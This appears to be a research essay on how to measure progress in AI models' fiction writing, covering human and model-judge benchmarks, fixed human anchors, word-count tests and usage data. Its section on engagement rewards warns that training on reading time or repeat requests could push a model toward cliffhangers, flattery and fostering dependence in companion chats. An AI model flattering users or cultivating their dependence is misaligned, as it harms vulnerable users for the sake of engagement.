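This ranking is the best available evidence that new models write better than old ones, because skilled readers judged the writing and every series' rating rose. The series that started lowest gained the most. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so Google's gain could be due to chance, and Claude Opus made no detectable progress from 4.6 to 4.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,118, well above every other model. The best models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Google had converged on scores between 1,061 and 1,075, but Fable 5's result shows that this range was not a ceiling. The ranking predates Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

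Surge AI criticises Arena because its users often spend only a few seconds on a vote and reward confident, polished prose. They may not notice, for example, that a character who sat down in a diner booth later falls off a chair. This worry is reasonable for close contests but seems to matter less for the broad order. Across the 12 models that appear in both rankings, from Fable 5 down to Llama 4 Maverick, the correlation between the two orders is about 0.88. In the blind experiments, trained and general readers could have opposite preferences when choosing between a person's prose and a model's, but they apparently agree much more when every text comes from a model.

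### Scores from model judges

EQ-Bench Creative Writing uses a language model to judge stories. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and the judge combines rubric marks with pairwise comparisons to produce an Elo rating. LLM Stats, which collects scores from many benchmarks, lists Grok 4.1 Thinking, a model from late 2025, as the leader with 1,722. *The best AI models for copywriting* (2026), published by EVY, a company that sells a writing tool, gives ratings of 2,216 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2,024 for GPT-5.5 as of 27 April 2026.

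Professional writers' judgements don't support leaps as large as the rise from 1,722 to 2,216, which implies that the newer model would win 94% of contests with the older one. The writers also disagree with the judge about models released at about the same time. The gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on EQ-Bench implies that Opus would win 75% of the time, but on Hemingway-bench both models score 1,038. EQ-Bench's judge for creative writing is a Claude model, according to Surge AI, and EQ-Bench names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge on its related test of emotional intelligence. A bias towards Claude models' style could explain part of the gap.

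Surge AI found that EQ-Bench's agreement with its expert writers fell as low as 43%, which is worse than chance. In one example, a user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and the expert called it "excessive to the point of parody". EQ-Bench's judge rated it above Gemini 3 Flash's story on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and avoiding clichés. The judge did mark Kimi's story down for verbosity and "poetic overload", but gave these faults too little weight. Kimi K2 was second on EQ-Bench at the time, but is 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench.

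Model judges and human readers disagree elsewhere too. In Mazur's ranking of April 2026, model judges put GPT-5.4 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th of 23, while Surge AI's writers put GPT-5.4 26th and Gemini 3.1 Pro third. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tested three ways of using model judges and found weak and inconsistent correlations with human rankings. A rising score from a model judge is therefore poor evidence that models are writing better, especially if developers have used similar judges in training.

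### What a fixed human anchor would add

Changes in scoring can also interrupt a benchmark's record of progress, a problem that better judges wouldn't solve. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes how Mazur's benchmark worked until August 2025. Each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, and every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. Seven language models answered 16 questions about each story, and the average of their answers gave a mark from 0 to 10. Mazur then switched to pairwise comparisons, which produce ratings centred on zero. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, stopped updating its record because a model's rating under the new system could change "without its stories changing".

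Suppose three models have ratings of −1, 0 and +1, and a much better model is added at +4. The average is now 1, so resetting it to 0 changes the ratings to −2, −1, 0 and +3. The first three models each lose a point even though their stories haven't changed. A developer could avoid this by permanently fixing one old model's rating. The scale would then show how much better new models are than that one, but not whether any of them is good.

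Human stories would supply the missing reference. A benchmark's developers could commission 200 short pieces from skilled writers, mix them with the models' answers to the same prompts, and fix the human pieces' average rating at 1,500. A model rated 1,400 would then beat the human pieces 36% of the time, and a successor rated 1,480 would beat them 47% of the time. These percentages would be comparable from year to year as long as readers' standards stayed the same. At the $75 per excerpt that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their MFA writers, the 200 pieces would cost $15,000.

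One set of human work would not be enough for long. When a model wins nearly all or nearly none of its contests, further improvement hardly changes the percentage, so the human work should come from weak, competent and excellent writers. The pieces would also have to stay off the internet, or models could learn from them. Readers who have seen hundreds of model stories may tire of the style, which would lower the models' win rates even if the stories were as good as before.

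### Tests that count words

A program can count some features of prose, so these can be scored on a fixed scale. NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* test measures how well models avoid the stock words associated with AI writing. On one set of requests with detailed writing rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41%, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both about 45%, and Opus 4.6 about 50%. OpenAI's newer models didn't improve steadily, with GPT-5 scoring 62.5%, GPT-5.1 49.9% and GPT-5.2 57.5%. All of these models scored far higher than GPT-4o, which got about 3% on the test as a whole.

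NC-Bench's *Sentence opener variety*, which measures how much a model varies the way its sentences begin, shows the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.7% and Opus 4.6 only 55.1%, while GPT-5 scored 44.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 42.7%. Surge AI's writers still rated Opus 4.6 well above most models, so readers can evidently like prose that scores low on this measure. Developers can easily train a model to avoid words that critics mock, but doing so may leave the rest of its writing unchanged.

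### What laboratories have said and done

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced "a new model that is good at creative writing" and posted its roughly thousand-word story about AI and grief. This was the metafiction that Andy Liu found so hard to judge. Axios' *AI's creative block* (2025) acknowledged the story's technical skill but, like many people who replied to Altman, found it "more exercise than expression". The article argued that a model has no experience of the world and no urge to share any. That lack may matter to readers who want contact with another person, but it doesn't predict how well a story will do in a blind comparison.

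OpenAI had different priorities when it launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Where *GPT-6 Astra* discusses writing, it promises clear, well-structured documents that match the user's style and leave out unnecessary information. These qualities are useful in a report, but a short story may depend on a detail that seems unnecessary when it first appears.

At the same launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI. The FrontierMath problems have definite answers, so a score of 98% means that the model has almost exhausted the test. Fiction has no comparable measure, and a rating of 1,525 shows only that voters slightly prefer one model's stories to another's. These results are consistent with writing having fallen far behind mathematics, but the two measures are too different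 for anyone to calculate the gap.

Jasmine Sun made the case against writing by language models in a 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, after interviewing researchers, engineers, authors and data labellers. In a newsletter about the essay, Sun attributes the weakness of models' prose to a combination of how companies train them, what companies find profitable, what consumers like, and something special about literature. Sun also cites the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology executive Patrick Collison, neither of whom is a pessimist about technology. When offering grants for new art, they wrote that they hadn't seen "much great work that only uses AI".

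There is evidence for the first three explanations. Post-training narrows what models write, laboratories put more effort into code, and general readers somewhat prefer the usual model style to MFA writers' imitations. All three could change if a company decided fiction was worth the effort. The fourth could be a permanent obstacle, but it is the hardest to test. Fine-tuning on a single author's books also removed much of trained readers' dislike of model writing, even though nothing about literature had changed.

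The essayist Gwern (2025), in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, was more hopeful about models as collaborators. Gwern thought that by mid-2025 a person could get good work out of a model by having it propose many ideas, rank them and develop the best. Cowen and Collison's remark concerns work made by AI alone, so both assessments may be right. Gwern also suspected that there was no substitute for a large model in creative work. GPT-4.5's high place on Arena fits that suspicion, though one model isn't enough to confirm it.

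### Progress below the threshold

Critics such as Cowen and Collison ask whether models have produced anything great, while an editor asks whether a story is good enough to print. Both answers can stay "no" for years while models steadily improve, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

Suppose the quality of a model's stories follows a bell curve, and the average story from the first generation is four standard deviations below an editor's standard. Each new generation raises the average by one standard deviation. An editor who reads 1,000 stories from each of five generations will accept about 0, 1, 23, 159 and 500. Although the average improves steadily, the editor sees almost nothing worth printing from the first two generations, and by the fifth the ability seems to have arrived suddenly.

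A test that requires a completely correct program gives zero both to a model that gets half the parts right and to one that gets none. Scoring each part would separate them. Pairwise comparison can similarly detect partial progress in fiction, because a reader can say which of two unpublishable stories is better. The Hemingway-bench ratings show such gradual gains, so people who see no progress in model fiction are probably mistaken.

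The example assumes that improvement never slows down, so it doesn't show that models will cross the threshold. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the average would rise by less than two standard deviations in total, and the editor would never accept more than about 2% of the stories. We can't tell from Hemingway-bench which will happen, because it contains no human stories to show where the editor's standard lies. The threshold argument means that a long run of failures doesn't prove a limit, but it gives no reason to expect success.

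### What people use models for

People already use models for a lot of fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), Walsh and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and counted 195,271 English-language conversations that involved fiction, or 34% of their sample of more than 500,000.

Two percent of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Walsh and colleagues estimate that there were about 10,000 fiction users, so roughly 200 people averaged nearly 800 conversations each, while the others averaged about four. Fiction made up 34% of all conversations but only 7.1% when Walsh and colleagues counted one conversation per user, which better describes what a typical user wants. They think similar heavy users are probably "compulsively generating fiction" with other chatbots too. They also note that fan-fiction sites have long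 had heavy users, so the pattern didn't begin with AI.

Many of these users may not want a finished story. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined what Reddit users wrote about Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented or borrowed characters. Some use it to get past writer's block or develop a character. Others replay the plot of a show with a different outcome, and one described putting a worrying character through therapy. They value the chatbot as a partner whose next line they can't predict. A transcript of these chats might bore anyone else, so leaderboards that compare finished texts don't measure much of what these users enjoy.

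### Reading time and repeat requests as a reward

So much use produces data that a developer could train on. The developer could reward a model for the minutes a user spends reading, or for a request for another chapter. This reward would have advantages over a model judge because it comes from people reading for their own purposes, costs almost nothing, and stays up to date as the model changes.

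A measure of return visits would also discourage sameness, which existing benchmarks don't penalise, as Gwern notes in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*. A reader who has had nine stories about lighthouse keepers may well give up on the tenth, and the measure would record that.

Attention and quality are different things. Suppose a model writes two versions of the story about the bear and the seal. One ends with the bear getting home, and the other stops as the ice cracks beneath them. If 30% of readers ask for more after the first and 60% after the second, training on those requests will favour the cliffhanger, and in time the model may stop writing endings. The data would not show whether readers who closed the app were satisfied or bored.

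Reading time is also ambiguous. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word story takes eight minutes and a 1,000-word story takes four, so total reading time favours longer stories. Dividing by word count corrects for length but favours slow reading, and readers may slow down because a sentence is beautiful or because it is confusing. Requests for another version are just as ambiguous, since people make them both when they loved the first version and when they hated it.

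If the WildChat pattern held, the 2% who use the model most would also have at least four times as much influence on it as everyone else combined. Giving each person equal weight would fix that, but the reward would still favour whatever prolongs the conversation. For someone who talks to an invented lover every night, that would include flattery and dependence. A company might profit from this, and its measurements would keep improving.

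In a small public experiment, the website Narrator.sh ranks models by views, bookmarks and comments on their fiction, though it does not use this engagement as a training reward. The Biggish's *New LLM leaderboard ranks creative writing by reader engagement, not test scores* reports that the early rankings were based on nine novels and 15 chapters. Qwen3-8B, a small model, led the category for plot ideas with an average of 51 views per story. With so few books, one appealing title could determine the rankings.

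A safer use of such data would be to compare whole models. A company could randomly assign users to one of two versions and ask them a month later which stories they remembered and whether they were glad to have read them. This would produce far too few results to train on directly, but it would help the company check whether training on its existing reward is improving the stories.

### Agents, magazines and editors

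*If you think AI can write your book* (Bransford, 2026), a November blog post by a published novelist who also works as an editor, describes literary agents receiving AI-written queries, journals "drowning" in AI-written short stories, and freelance editors whose clients want them to make AI-written novels sound human. The post gives no figures. These accounts show how easy it has become to submit a story, but they are little evidence of the best that models can write, because people who send out unedited model prose are unlikely to be the most careful users.

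Bransford's more informative explanation of the problem is that ideas are the easy part of a book, and models can have interesting ones. Readers keep going because of the voice and the connecting passages that inexperienced writers treat as filler. Spangher and colleagues' results fit this view, since written criteria captured escalation and payoff better than voice.

Bransford asked Claude Opus 5.5 for the opening of a children's novel in Bransford's own style, about a 12-year-old who tricks an evil bank into buying a school. Bransford judged the imitation poor, although Anthropic had used pirated copies of the novels. Bransford made only one attempt, with a one-sentence prompt, and knew which text was the model's. Trained readers in the MFA experiment also disliked imitations produced by prompting alone, but they liked those from fine-tuned models. A stronger test would be to fine-tune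 a model on Bransford's novels and ask children, the intended readers, which opening makes them want to keep reading.
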